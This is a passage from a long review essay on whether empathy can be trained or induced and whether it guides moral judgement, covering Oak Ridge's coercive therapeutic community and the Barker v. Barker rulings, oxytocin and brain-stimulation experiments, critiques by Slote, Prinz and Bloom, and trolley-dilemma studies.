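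Some courses use meditation to cultivate concern. A 2018 review of meditation trials by Ute Kreplin and colleagues found that compassion increased only when one of a study's authors had taught the course or when the comparison group had done nothing. This suggests that enthusiasm and expectation may explain much of the benefit.

A few experiments have measured behaviour. In a 2013 study by Helen Weng and colleagues, volunteers used recordings to practise either compassion or a technique for controlling their own emotions, for half an hour a day over two weeks. The 41 participants then watched one player in an online game treat another unfairly, and could spend up to $5 of their own money to make the unfair player compensate the victim. The compassion group spent an average of $1.14, compared with $0.62 in the other group. The participants were spending real money, but they played the game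 soon after the training and had volunteered for a study of it.

The kind of empathy a course produces also matters. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained volunteers to share the feelings of people they saw suffering in videos, and this made the volunteers feel worse. When they then trained the same volunteers in compassion, the volunteers' mood recovered. A course meant to help people stay at a patient's bedside would do better to teach compassion than shared distress.

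Zaki thinks that teaching the skills of empathy is not enough, because people often fail to empathise for lack of motivation. They avoid empathy when it would be painful or expensive, or would put them at a disadvantage to a competitor. In experiments he describes, people who came to believe that empathy can grow were more willing to try to empathise, especially when they expected it to be painful. This would explain why courses work best for people who already want to be good at empathy.

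### Victim empathy in prison

From the early 1990s until 2017, prisons in England and Wales ran the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme. Men met in groups to discuss what had led to their offences, question the excuses they made and plan how to avoid offending again. In the victim empathy part, they might describe the offence from the victim's point of view or act it out as the victim. They could refuse to join, but those hoping for parole had a strong reason to agree.

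Aidan Mews, Laura Di Bella and Mark Purver evaluated the programme for the Ministry of Justice in 2017. They compared 2,562 men who had started it between 2000 and 2012 with 13,219 sex offenders who had not, matching the groups on 87 characteristics. Over an average of 8.2 years, 10.0 per cent of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0 per cent of the others. For offences involving images of children, the figures were 4.4 and 2.9 per cent. If the programme caused the whole difference in sexual offending, about 51 more of the treated men reoffended than would have without it.

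The programme may not have caused the higher reoffending among the men it treated. The researchers lacked good information on some predictors of reoffending, including how strongly each man was attracted to children, and prisons may have steered riskier men into treatment. Even if the programme did harm, victim empathy was only one of its components. Listening to other men talk about their crimes week after week might have made those crimes seem more ordinary.

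Victim empathy may also not have been a useful target. In 2005 Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon combined many studies of sex offenders and found that men who showed little empathy for their victims were no more likely to reoffend than men who showed a lot. Prisoners have good reasons to express remorse they don't feel, so perhaps the measures were poor. But a prison that trains victim empathy has to rely on such measures to know whether the training has worked.

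### The unit at Oak Ridge

An extreme attempt to force people to care about each other took place at Oak Ridge, the maximum-security division of a mental hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Morgan (2020), the judge in *Barker v. Barker*, described it in detail after 28 former patients sued the province and two psychiatrists. According to the judgment, the hospital had mainly kept patients locked up for life until its superintendent, Barry Boyd, decided to prepare them for release. In 1965 Boyd hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker to develop a treatment unit.

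Barker did not have enough staff for ordinary psychotherapy. He borrowed the idea of a therapeutic community from the British psychiatrist Maxwell Jones, whose patients shared decisions and helped to treat one another. He took the ideal of direct, honest dialogue from the philosopher Martin Buber. Barker believed that mental illness was basically a breakdown in communication, and that violent men would become less violent if they learned to communicate. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) describes the aim as developing the patients' empathy and sense of responsibility for each other.

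Unlike Jones, Barker relied on force. He defended it in a 1968 article that he wrote with a patient who had killed his girlfriend, calling it a "goad to freedom" for people who did not recognise that they were ill and would remain locked up until they changed. Boyd told a BBC interviewer in 1975 that the unit used techniques similar to brainwashing, including group pressure, drugs and sleep deprivation, though he disliked the word.

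Patients ran most of the unit. A former director recalled that there were three nurses for 150 patients. Committees of patients recommended drugs, restraints and punishments for other patients, and staff approved the recommendations only at the last stage. The former director also agreed that nine times out of ten the patients who acted as "teachers" were psychopaths.

Morgan describes three programmes:

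- Defence Disruptive Therapy used amphetamines, scopolamine, alcohol and, from 1967, LSD to break down a patient's mental defences. Barker himself reported delirium, hallucinations, vomiting and paranoia. Other patients watched over the drugged man, sometimes strapped to him at the wrist. An English psychiatrist who visited in about 1970 understood that the staff handcuffed men together so that they would learn to think about somebody else.
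- The Total Encounter Capsule was a windowless room, eight feet by ten, where the lights never went off. Groups of naked patients stayed there for up to eleven days, taking liquid food through straws in the wall.
- The Motivation, Attitude, Participation Program was for patients who disrupted the unit or withdrew from it. After several days alone in a bare cell, a man sat on a hard floor with his legs straight out for sessions of about four hours. He could move only four times in a session, with a patient's permission, and needed fourteen perfect days in a row to get out.

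Researchers who evaluated the unit for the Ontario Ombudsman in 1977 called it "an exciting program" but also wrote of "mental torment" in its disciplinary part. Barker reported in a medical journal that 90 per cent of patients found the Capsule helpful. This figure is nearly worthless as evidence because the men depended on the staff for their release. Barker's successor, Gary Maier, later described the programmes as the "principal door to freedom" and said that men who did not take part could expect to stay for a decade or more.

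In 1975 Maier gave LSD to 26 men at once. The attendants rebelled because they could no longer keep the place secure, and Boyd blocked approval of further sessions until the dispute was settled. The unit continued in some form until 1983.

### What the men did afterwards

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, studied 176 men who had spent at least two years in the therapeutic community during its busiest period. They matched the men with offenders of similar age, criminal history and most recent offence who had not been there, nearly all of whom had gone to prison instead. They used hospital files to score each man for psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, deceit and lack of remorse, and counted new offences over an average of more than ten years.

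Skeem and colleagues give the results:

| Men | New violent offence: Oak Ridge | New violent offence: comparison | Any new offence: Oak Ridge | Any new offence: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 77% | 55% | 87% | 90% |
| Not psychopathic | 22% | 39% | 44% | 58% |

Among psychopathic men, the rate of violence was 22 percentage points higher for those who were treated than for those who were not. Among the other men, it was 17 points lower with treatment. If the programme caused both differences, it would have reduced the number of violent men in any group where fewer than about 44 per cent were psychopathic. A utilitarian would still have to subtract the patients' suffering from that benefit, and would have good reason to look for a programme that helped the same men without the drugs and the floor.

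The study counted offences and did not test whether anyone's empathy had changed. It therefore cannot confirm the popular and plausible explanation that the unit made psychopaths better at exploiting people by teaching them to understand other people's feelings without teaching them to care.

Another possible explanation, according to Skeem and colleagues, is that the psychopathic patients became more violent because they had received more punishment, or less treatment, than the others. They went to the disciplinary programme and to seclusion more often, and men who did so were more likely to reoffend. As far as Skeem and colleagues knew, nobody had tested whether the effect of the unit remained after allowing for these differences.

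The lack of random assignment also weakens the comparison. Courts and doctors had sent one group to hospital and the other to prison, presumably for reasons that matching on three characteristics could not fully capture. Because the unit combined talk, drugs, nudity and punishment, comparing hospital with prison cannot show which of them mattered.

A later English study, which followed 278 men from seven prisons for two years, seemed to support the exploitation explanation. Among men who scored high on the manipulative and callous traits of psychopathy, 86 per cent of those who took short courses in anger management and social skills reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not take them. But the researchers found a similar pattern for educational and vocational courses, which are unlikely to teach manipulation.

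The Oak Ridge results give reason to doubt the programme's own methods, but many clinicians concluded from them that treatment in general makes psychopaths worse. Skeem and colleagues tested this conclusion with 871 patients from ordinary psychiatric hospitals, 72 of whom were psychopathic. The psychopathic patients were about as likely as the others to become less violent if they received enough outpatient treatment, though, as at Oak Ridge, patients had not been assigned to treatment at random. The psychologist Devon Polaschek, quoted in Science News' *Rehab for psychopaths*, also says that better-designed prison programmes can reduce violence among psychopathic offenders.

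### The judgments in Barker v. Barker

The former patients sued in 2000, and the case reached trial in 2019. Eight of the 28 had died by the time of the judgment. The patients' lawyers called the programmes human experiments. The defendants argued that the programmes were treatment, and the province's lawyers produced consent forms that patients had signed.

Morgan found that the programs were both treatment and research. He judged them unproven and "ultimately ineffective" as treatment, and haphazard as research. He also found that consent fell well below the ethical standards of the time. Maier admitted that he, Barker and Boyd had all believed they could use the drugs and the Capsule whether or not patients agreed. In 1977, Boyd suggested that some patients who kept asking to leave therapy should lose all privileges and be left in their rooms.

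An expert witness for the defence had once written that students are under undue pressure if their professor hints that joining a study may affect their grades. The judge, Morgan, reasoned that the pressure must be far greater when release from a maximum-security institution is at stake. Another defence witness agreed that forced nudity would degrade anyone, and explained that the aim was to weaken patients' mental defences. Morgan concluded that the degradation was intentional.

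In *Barker v. Barker* (2022), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the main result. McKiernan (2022) reports in *Court of Appeal decision ‘monumental victory’ for psychiatric patients* that the judges held the province and both doctors liable for breaching their fiduciary duty to act in the patients' interests. They were liable to every plaintiff except one, who had never taken part in the programmes. The trial judge had awarded plaintiffs between $1,000 and $2.7 million each, and the appeal judges upheld punitive damages for 14 people.

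They overturned the finding that the doctors had committed assault against all the plaintiffs. Accounts of the rest of the ruling differ. According to McKiernan, the court upheld a finding of battery for nine patients whom the doctors had drugged directly, and reduced some of the damages. The law firm Blaney McMurtry's *Court Of Appeal Summaries (July 25, 2022)* (2022) says the court rejected both assault and battery, and changed only the interest on the damages. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal.

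The courts were deciding whether the doctors had wronged and harmed these particular patients, not whether the unit reduced crime. The patients who did better after leaving Oak Ridge had also been unable to consent freely to the programme.

### Oxytocin

Drugs at Oak Ridge were meant to make men more emotionally receptive. More recently, researchers have tried to produce empathy directly with oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and attachment. They usually spray a single dose into volunteers' noses and test them within an hour or two.

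In a famous but small experiment from 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a game in which one player could send money to a stranger. The researchers tripled the money, but the stranger could keep all of it. Of the 29 men who had taken oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who had taken a placebo.

*Oxytocin, Empathy and Human Enhancement* (Lara, 2017) describes three ways in which oxytocin might increase empathy. It may calm people who would otherwise be overwhelmed by another's distress, help people notice what others are feeling, and make them more willing to help. Lara cites experiments for each, including one in which oxytocin strengthened emotional but not cognitive empathy. But he also lists many studies in which it had little effect or the opposite effect. The benefits seem to be weaker among strangers and in competition, and weak or even reversed in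 people with aggressive tendencies, who are the people a government would most want to give it to.

Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin could make people favour their own group. In experiments published in 2010, men who had taken it were more generous to members of their own team and more willing to act against a rival team that threatened them. In 2011 De Dreu's group gave Dutch men dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several. Men who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone with an Arab or German name than someone with a Dutch name, while men who had taken a placebo showed no such difference. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and nobody knows whether the drug would change what people do in an emergency.

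Critics of moral bioenhancement often cite these findings, but they come from the same kind of small experiment as the encouraging ones. In 2016 Anthony Lane and colleagues combined all eight oxytocin experiments from their laboratory, including those they had been unable to publish. The average effect across the 453 participants was close to zero. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the trust game with 677 participants, having announced their methods in advance, and found no overall effect on trust. Lara's explanation that oxytocin works only in certain people and situations may still be correct, but a drug with no effect would also seem to help in some small studies and harm in others.

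Even if the oxytocin results were reliable, they would only show how one dose affects behaviour over a few minutes, with small sums of money at stake. Nobody has shown that taking oxytocin every day makes people kinder to their neighbours.

### Stimulating the brain

Researchers can also temporarily change brain activity with a magnetic coil held near the head or a weak current passed through the scalp. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), a handbook chapter, cites studies in which stimulation changed people's judgements about fairness and harm, but warns that the situations were so contrived that the practical implications are unclear. According to the chapter, trials of drugs that reduced aggression in violent offenders with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder provide more realistic evidence. It is uncertain whether such drugs improve people's morals or only control their behaviour.

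Some experiments have changed people's conduct without changing their judgement. In 2006 Daria Knoch and colleagues used a magnetic coil to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, while volunteers decided whether to accept small shares of a sum of money. The disruption led them to accept more of the offers, though they still judged them unfair.

Christian Ruff and colleagues applied a current to a nearby area in 2013. Volunteers decided how much money to share with another player, who in some rounds could punish them for sharing too little. One direction of current made them share more when they faced punishment and less when they did not. Reversing the current reversed both effects. Neither current changed their beliefs about what was fair. In Mill's terms, the first current strengthened the effect of the external sanction but weakened whatever had made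 people share without one. An authority that observed people only under threat of punishment would have concluded that this current improved their behaviour.

In 2018, Olivia Choy and colleagues gave 81 healthy adults twenty minutes of real or sham electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex. A day later, those who had received the real current said they were less likely to commit an assault described in a story, and thought it more wrong, than the sham group did. But when the experiment measured aggressive behaviour by having participants stick pins into a computer image of a doll representing someone they knew, both groups used about as many pins. In 2026, Jie Hu, Ruff and colleagues reported that a current designed to synchronise activity in the front and back of the brain made 44 volunteers somewhat more generous when dividing money with a stranger.

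All these people had volunteered, and the researchers tested them within minutes or a day. The experiments can show that a brain area affects a choice in a laboratory game, but not that the person now cares more about anyone, because a player may share more out of concern, caution or a weaker interest in money.

### When pressure backfires

Social pressure is a cheaper and far more common way to produce empathy than brain stimulation. Zaki cites experiments in which people who believed that their peers valued empathy acted more empathically, even towards members of other groups. But the effect seems to depend on whether people feel that others are setting an example or giving an order.

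In 2011 Lisa Legault, Jennifer Gutsell and Michael Inzlicht gave non-black students in Toronto one of two brochures against prejudice. The first explained why people might value equality for themselves, while the second told readers that they ought to be unprejudiced and stressed the social demand to comply. Compared with students who read neither, those who read the first brochure then expressed less prejudice and those who read the second expressed more. A second experiment, which used questionnaires to prompt the same two kinds of motivation, gave similar results.

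The students answered questions a few minutes after reading, so the experiments measured attitudes and perhaps irritation, not how anyone treated a black classmate. A much larger study during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests such effects may be small. Researchers sent controlling or supportive messages about social distancing to more than 25,000 people in 89 countries. The controlling message produced more defiance than the supportive one, but neither changed what people said they intended to do.

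Similarly, requiring people to help may make some of them less willing to help later. In 1999 Arthur Stukas, Mark Snyder and Gil Clary studied students who had to do community service to graduate. Normally, the more someone has volunteered before, the more they expect to volunteer in future, but this was not true of students who felt that others were controlling them. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers required some students to help and gave others a choice. Among students who had said they would be unlikely to volunteer freely, the group the requirement was meant to persuade, those required to help were less willing to help in future than those given a choice. The requirement made little difference to students who were already inclined to help.

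The experiment measured intentions after a single task, but a change in Ontario's school system let researchers study later behaviour. The province began requiring 40 hours of community service from high-school students at about the same time as it shortened high school by a year. Two year groups therefore reached university together, and only one had faced the requirement. In 2007 Ailsa Henderson and colleagues compared them and found that the requirement had neither reduced nor noticeably increased later volunteering. But the study included only students who had gone on to university, so it left out many teenagers who might have resented the 40 hours most.

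## Whether empathy leads to right judgements

People who feel more for others after a course or a drug may still misjudge what they ought to do for them. Slote's theory largely rules this out. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he argued that an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. If he is right, we don't need a separate standard, such as total welfare, to judge whether a fully empathic person has acted wrongly.

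### Slote's test of wrong acts

Slote's main evidence is that many common moral distinctions follow differences in how easily people empathise. Most people think it worse to walk past a child drowning in a pond than to let a distant child die by not giving to charity, and they empathise more with the drowning child. They would spend money on rescuing trapped miners rather than on equipment that would save more miners in future. They also think killing is worse than letting die, and they recoil more from causing harm than from allowing it. Slote concludes that differences in empathy explain why these acts differ morally.

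The same pattern would appear if empathy caused these judgements without justifying them. For example, if a judge always gave tall men shorter sentences, height would predict his sentences well, even though tall men are no less guilty than others.

Slote's test also depends on what "fully developed" means. If it means the empathy that healthy adults normally reach, the test will contain any bias they normally have, including one towards their own race. If it means empathy without the biases that matter morally, we need to know beforehand which biases those are. Slote can reply that racial bias comes from a bad upbringing and would disappear with proper development, while the greater pull of the child in the pond would remain. That may be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if healthy development removed exactly the biases we object to.

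Slote's test also seems to count some acts as wrong that look right. Mill gives the example of a man who saves someone from drowning in the hope of a reward, which shows little concern for the person he saves. By Mill's standard, the man acts rightly, though he may have a poor character. Slote's test makes it hard to judge the act separately from the man's character.

### Prinz on judging without empathy

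Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, agrees with Slote that moral judgements consist of feelings but denies that empathy is one of them. Slote says that when we approve of a woman who gives to the needy, we are empathising with her kind motives. Prinz answers that our feelings differ from hers, since she probably looks down on the needy with pity, while we look up to her with admiration. Slote describes disapproval as a felt lack of empathy with the wrongdoer's motives. But we also lack empathy with people whose tastes baffle us, and we don't blame them for those tastes.

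Prinz also argues that people often judge an act without empathising first. We are angry at a pickpocket even if his victim hasn't noticed the theft and feels nothing. We condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it. A man who is furious at the burglar who robbed him is making a moral judgement, but it makes little sense to say he empathises with himself.

A defender of empathy might say that it matters earlier, when children learn moral rules, and cite psychopaths, who lack empathy and seem not to grasp those rules. Prinz replies that psychopaths also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so the punishments that teach other children have less effect on them. He adds that autistic people can learn moral rules even when they score low on empathy questionnaires. The evidence from autism is less clear, because in another study autistic children reacted normally to upsetting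 photographs.

Prinz's more important claim is that empathy misleads us. Showing that it is unnecessary would be less damaging, since it could still be useful. He cites research in which mock jurors chose harsher sentences when the victim was visibly emotional and lighter ones when the defendant showed regret. But a composed victim may have suffered just as much, and a defendant may only be pretending to be sorry. Someone's distress may not even show that anybody has wronged him. A remark may hurt a man because his own values are bad, and he may be better for having heard it.

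According to Prinz, empathy is also a weak guide to large problems, because "we ignore the forest fire, while watering a smoldering tree". He would rather people feel anger and guilt about kinds of act, such as torture or theft, without thinking about particular victims. He recommends deciding which distant people to help by comparing costs and benefits "with empathetic blinders on".

Persson and Savulescu object that children can learn to feel outrage at almost anything, including working on Sundays. To explain why torture is wrong and Sunday work is not, we have to ask whom each harms, which means thinking about victims again. That is a good reply to Prinz's proposal about anger, but it doesn't show that we have to share the victims' feelings. We can use cognitive empathy and evidence to find out that torture harms people and Sunday work does not.

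### Bloom's alternative

In a 2014 essay in the Boston Review, Bloom accepts that empathy makes people more likely to help, but argues that it makes them help the wrong people. We empathise more with people who are attractive or resemble us, and we respond to one person's story but hardly at all to statistics. Bloom therefore thinks that governments would make fairer decisions about vaccination, climate change and foreign aid if they put empathy aside. He recommends compassion directed by reason instead.

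Bloom had once thought that empathy was at least good for private life, but came to doubt this too. An elderly relative of his who had cancer liked doctors to listen and understand, but benefited most from those who stayed calm when he was anxious. Bloom thinks that constantly sharing other people's distress is harmful. He describes a questionnaire with statements such as "I can't say no when someone asks for help". People who agree strongly with them tend to support others without receiving support themselves, and are more prone to depression and anxiety.

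Bloom also disputes that people are cruel because they lack empathy. He cites a review in which differences in empathy accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression, a correlation of about 0.1. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 53 per cent of people with below-average empathy are more aggressive than average, compared with 47 per cent of everyone else.

Bloom complains that many studies linking empathy to kindness are poor because they rely on what people say about themselves. Studies of aggression often have the same fault, so the true relationship between empathy and aggression could be stronger than 0.1. But anyone who hopes to prevent violence by increasing empathy would need that relationship to be much stronger.

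### A sick child on a waiting list

Critics of empathy often cite a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, which Peterson (2017) describes in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* Students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill child whom the researchers had invented. She was on a waiting list for a medicine that would improve her remaining life but not cure her. The researchers asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to listen objectively. They then let every student move her up the list, after explaining that this would push back children who had waited longer or were more seriously ill. Of the students who had imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with about a third of the others.

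The harm that moving Sheri up the list would have done depends on how much the other children were suffering. Suppose forty are ahead of her and one starts treatment each week. Moving her to the front gives her the medicine forty weeks sooner and makes each of the others wait a week longer, so the total waiting time stays the same. If untreated children all suffer equally, a utilitarian has no objection, although the move is still unfair. But if Sheri suffers 2 units a week and each of the others 3, the move spares her 80 units and adds 120 to their suffering. The students knew that some of the other children were sicker, so most of those who had imagined Sheri's feelings chose badly on both utilitarian grounds and grounds of fairness.

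In another of the team's experiments, participants had to assign tasks to other people, one of whom was in personal difficulty. Those who felt empathy for this person were more likely to favour them, but they agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use empathy as a motive for obeying a moral standard, because empathy motivated these participants to disobey a standard they accepted.

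Prinz uses the waiting-list experiment to support his case, but he also claims that empathy is not very effective at motivating people. As Persson and Savulescu point out, this claim is hard to reconcile with the experiment's evidence that empathy leads people to favour someone.

The experiment is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace empathy with concern, because the students rated how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt. Peterson notes that these ratings don't measure shared feeling. They are much closer to the concern Prinz prefers to empathy and the compassion Bloom recommends. The experiment therefore supports Persson and Savulescu's view that concern is biased too. It doesn't refute Bloom, who wants reason to direct compassion, but it shows that compassion would need a lot of direction.

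### One child or many

In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known experiments on identified victims, people whom a donor knows by name, picture or story. They paid each participant $5 for answering an unrelated survey, then gave them a charity's request for donations. Participants who read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

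The last figure should worry defenders of reason, because the extra information made people less generous to Rokia instead of more generous to everyone else. In another of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that people give more to identified victims. This reduced gifts to the girl but hardly changed gifts to unidentified victims.

In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated two of these experiments online with about 1,000 people and found no preference for the identified child. They also reanalysed earlier research and concluded that journals had probably published too many positive results. Their participants only said what they would give, whereas those in 2007 gave real money, so a smaller effect is still possible. Maier and colleagues suggested that people may take little notice of the number of victims. If so, Bloom's complaint about numbers is still sound,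 but he has less reason to say that we care more about one victim than about many.

Peterson discusses an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov that compared a single child who needed medicine with a group of eight. People were willing to give more for the single child even when they knew the names and faces of all eight. The extra giving was associated with the donors' own distress, not their sympathy. Peterson also doubts that the donors were doing anything wrong. If the medicine costs $80 per child, a donor with $80 can buy it for one child, but giving eight children $10 each may help nobody.

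### Whose pain people notice

There is better evidence that people respond more to members of their own group. In 2009 Xiaojing Xu and colleagues scanned the brains of Chinese and white volunteers while they watched videos of a needle or a cotton bud touching someone's cheek. Regions that respond to other people's pain were more active when the person in the video was of the volunteer's own race. The researchers did not ask anyone to help, and the differences in brain activity were unrelated to how empathic the volunteers said they felt. Peterson reasonably concludes that the study shows a bias in people's responses but does not show that this bias affects what they do.

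In a small Swiss experiment published in 2010, Grit Hein and colleagues had football fans watch a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could offer to take some of the pain themselves, and did so more often for a supporter of their own team. Such bias can harm people even when nobody is competing with them for help, since rival fans were in just as much pain but were helped less often.

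Empathy across groups can improve relations while leaving inequality in place. According to Zaki, members of disadvantaged groups who come to empathise with privileged people become more reluctant to criticise unequal access to education and other resources. Zaki also argues that empathy does not predict how sensitive people are to injustice, citing research by Jean Decety and Keith Yoder. They found that cognitive empathy and concern did predict sensitivity to injustice towards others, but shared feeling did not.

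### Looking away

People can also avoid situations in which they would feel empathy. In 1994 Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd let participants choose between a more and a less moving version of an appeal from a homeless man. Those who expected to be asked for a lot of help were less willing to hear the more moving version. In experiments that Daryl Cameron and colleagues reported in 2019, people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards. With one deck they had to feel what a person in a photograph was feeling, and with the other they had to describe the person's appearance. They chose empathy only about 35 per cent of the time, although it cost them no money.

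Compassion does not grow with the number of victims, perhaps partly because people avoid a feeling that could cost them money. In 2011 Cameron and Keith Payne had people read about either one child or eight children from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan. Readers who expected to be asked for money felt less compassion for the eight than for the one, but those who did not expect this showed no such drop.

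Zaki's point about motivation also replies to empathy's critics, who assume that we cannot control whom we empathise with, which would make the biases permanent. If people can choose to empathise, a person who wants to feel for a stranger may be able to. This is encouraging for individuals who want to overcome a bias, but less so for public decisions, because the people who would have to pay have the strongest motive to avoid empathising. Being able to choose also doesn't tell anyone whom to empathise with. Zaki accepts that utilitarian principles are a better guide for large groups, and his main claim for empathy is that it makes people act on their principles more forcefully.

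### Reflective empathy

Persson and Savulescu's remedy is reflective empathy, which means using reason to decide whose feelings to imagine and then deliberately imagining them. They compare it with planning for oneself. A man who learns that he will be in severe pain this evening automatically imagines it and tries to avoid it. If the pain is due next year, he hardly imagines it, but he can remind himself that it will be just as real and deliberately imagine it until he does something about it. In the same way, a person who feels repelled by someone dirty or disfigured can reflect that the other person's suffering is no less important, and then make an effort to imagine it. Persson and Savulescu also recommend empathising with people accused of wrongdoing as well as with their victims, because this restrains unjustified anger.

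The comparison is persuasive about motivation, but it also shows how limited their defence is. They say that anyone choosing in advance between a small pain today and a much larger one next week can easily see which is better, and that the hard part is sticking to the choice. They also allow that fair policies may be "best devised without empathy". On this account, people have already made the judgement by reasoning, and empathy helps them act on it.

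They argue for their advice but do not test it, though a test would be simple. The researchers could have asked the students to imagine another child on Sheri's list for as long as they imagined Sheri. If the students then left the list alone, that would suggest that directed empathy can correct a choice that undirected empathy distorts. But it would not show that the students could have worked out for themselves whom to imagine.

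### Empathy as a trained virtue

Peterson thinks that critics of empathy assume it is a fixed trait, like eye colour. Prinz says that we can no more overcome its limits than "ride a bicycle across the ocean". If people can learn to empathise better, Peterson argues, it makes more sense to train empathy than to suppress it. He regards it as a virtue in Aristotle's sense, a disposition that people develop through practice and that can go wrong through excess or deficiency. For example, a good teacher will speak differently to a timid student and an arrogant one when telling them that their essays are poor, but no simple rule specifies exactly how.

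Experiments on training offer some support for Peterson's claim that empathy can change, but the support is weaker than he suggests. He cites a study in which reading literary fiction made people better at recognising emotions, but later attempts to replicate it failed. The case against empathy also depends less than he says on empathy being fixed. If training made people only slightly less biased, Bloom could still sensibly advise a health minister to rely on something other than empathy.

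Peterson's best point is that many faults blamed on too much empathy come from too little. People who massacre their neighbours, for example, feel too little for them. The students who helped Sheri may also have felt too little for the other children, because they had heard only Sheri speak. But a health service could not use a method that required someone to listen to every child on a long waiting list.

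Calling empathy a virtue also leaves the main question open. Peterson says we should empathise in the right way, in the right amount and at the right time, so we still need to know what is right. He accepts this to some extent, since he wants empathy to work with reflection and other virtues, including courage. In his example, a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian child, made many people care about refugees in 2015. To decide which policy would help, they had to think about history, politics and how host countries would treat the newcomers. Empathy was valuable here because it drew people's attention to a moral problem, even though it could not solve it.

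### Pushing a man off a footbridge

Since empathy favours some people over others, we might expect very empathic people to disagree with utilitarians. Psychologists have mostly tested this with two trolley cases. In Thomson's switch case, a passer-by can divert a trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Many people approve of throwing the switch, but far fewer approve of pushing the man.

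Researchers usually call the judgement that one should push him "utilitarian". The label is imprecise, because Hare would not want anyone to grow up ready to push people off bridges, and a rule utilitarian might forbid pushing him.

Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave both cases and a questionnaire to 1,339 people online. The questionnaire measured concern for others, distress at other people's emotions, skill at taking another's point of view, and absorption in fictional characters. Only concern was clearly related to approval of pushing. The 213 people who would push the man averaged 20.5 for concern and those who would not averaged 24.4, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who would push would have the lower score about 69 per cent of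 the time.

Concern made no significant difference in the switch case. People who rejected both acts (24.2) were about as compassionate as those who accepted the switch but not the push (24.7). So the few who would push stand out for having less concern than everyone else.

Gleichgerrcht and Young found the same pattern in two further groups. They asked 896 people whether they would smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding, including the baby. They gave another 513 people Thomson's transplant case, and the 17 per cent who would take the patient's organs again had less concern than the rest. The same 513 people also considered whether to claim personal expenses as business costs on a tax return. Concern did not predict who would do so, which Gleichgerrcht and Young took as a sign that low concern goes with utilitarian judgement and not with selfishness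 in general. But tax fraud has no visible victim, and concern had not predicted judgements about the switch case either, which is equally impersonal. To test their interpretation properly, they would need a selfish act that hurts someone face to face.

### Why someone might approve of pushing

Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, describe two ways a person can reach a utilitarian judgement. They draw on the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which a quick emotional aversion to harming someone competes with slower reasoning about harms and benefits. A person may feel the aversion and overrule it after careful thought, or may feel too little aversion to need much thought. As evidence for the first, they report that people who enjoy effortful thinking tend to give more utilitarian answers, while stress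 makes such answers less common.

Their own study supports the second route. It examined alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions that often occurs with weak empathy. People with more alexithymia were more willing to approve of harming someone in cases like the footbridge, and Patil and Silani attribute this to reduced concern for the victim. But researchers can't assign alexithymia to participants, so something else about these people might explain both their lower concern and their answers.

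Molly Crockett and colleagues came closer to testing a cause in 2010. They gave healthy volunteers a placebo and a single dose of citalopram on different days. Citalopram is an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. On citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several when the harm was direct and emotionally vivid. The effect was stronger in people who were already highly empathic. Volunteers on citalopram were also less likely to punish another player for an unfair offer by rejecting it, which would have left both players with nothing. This suggests that the drug made people more reluctant to do harm rather than more concerned about everyone's welfare, since greater concern for everyone equally should have made them more willing to save the larger number.

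### Harming one person and helping strangers

Approving of the push is weak evidence that someone cares about everybody's welfare. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, asked 194 Americans about four cases like the footbridge. Those who approved of the sacrifices tended to score higher for psychopathic traits. They were also more tolerant of ordinary business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year, which an impartial utilitarian has no special reason to excuse.

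In a second study, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and decided how much to give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who made more "utilitarian" judgements gave slightly less. They were no more likely to identify with humanity as a whole, and they agreed somewhat more often that an action is rational only if it serves one's own interest. The correlation with giving was only −0.12, so most people who approved of the sacrifices were probably about as generous as anyone else. But if their judgements had come from concern for everyone, they should have been more generous. Two more studies found no link between approving of the sacrifices and thinking that people should make sacrifices of their own or help distant strangers.

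Kahane and Everett's team disagree with Gleichgerrcht and Young about which trait matters. In the first study, people with less concern for others were more likely to approve of sacrifice, but concern no longer predicted approval once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. The two are hard to separate because people with more psychopathic traits had much less concern, with a correlation of −0.51. The psychopathy questionnaire also partly measures concern, since it includes statements about not caring what happens to life's losers.

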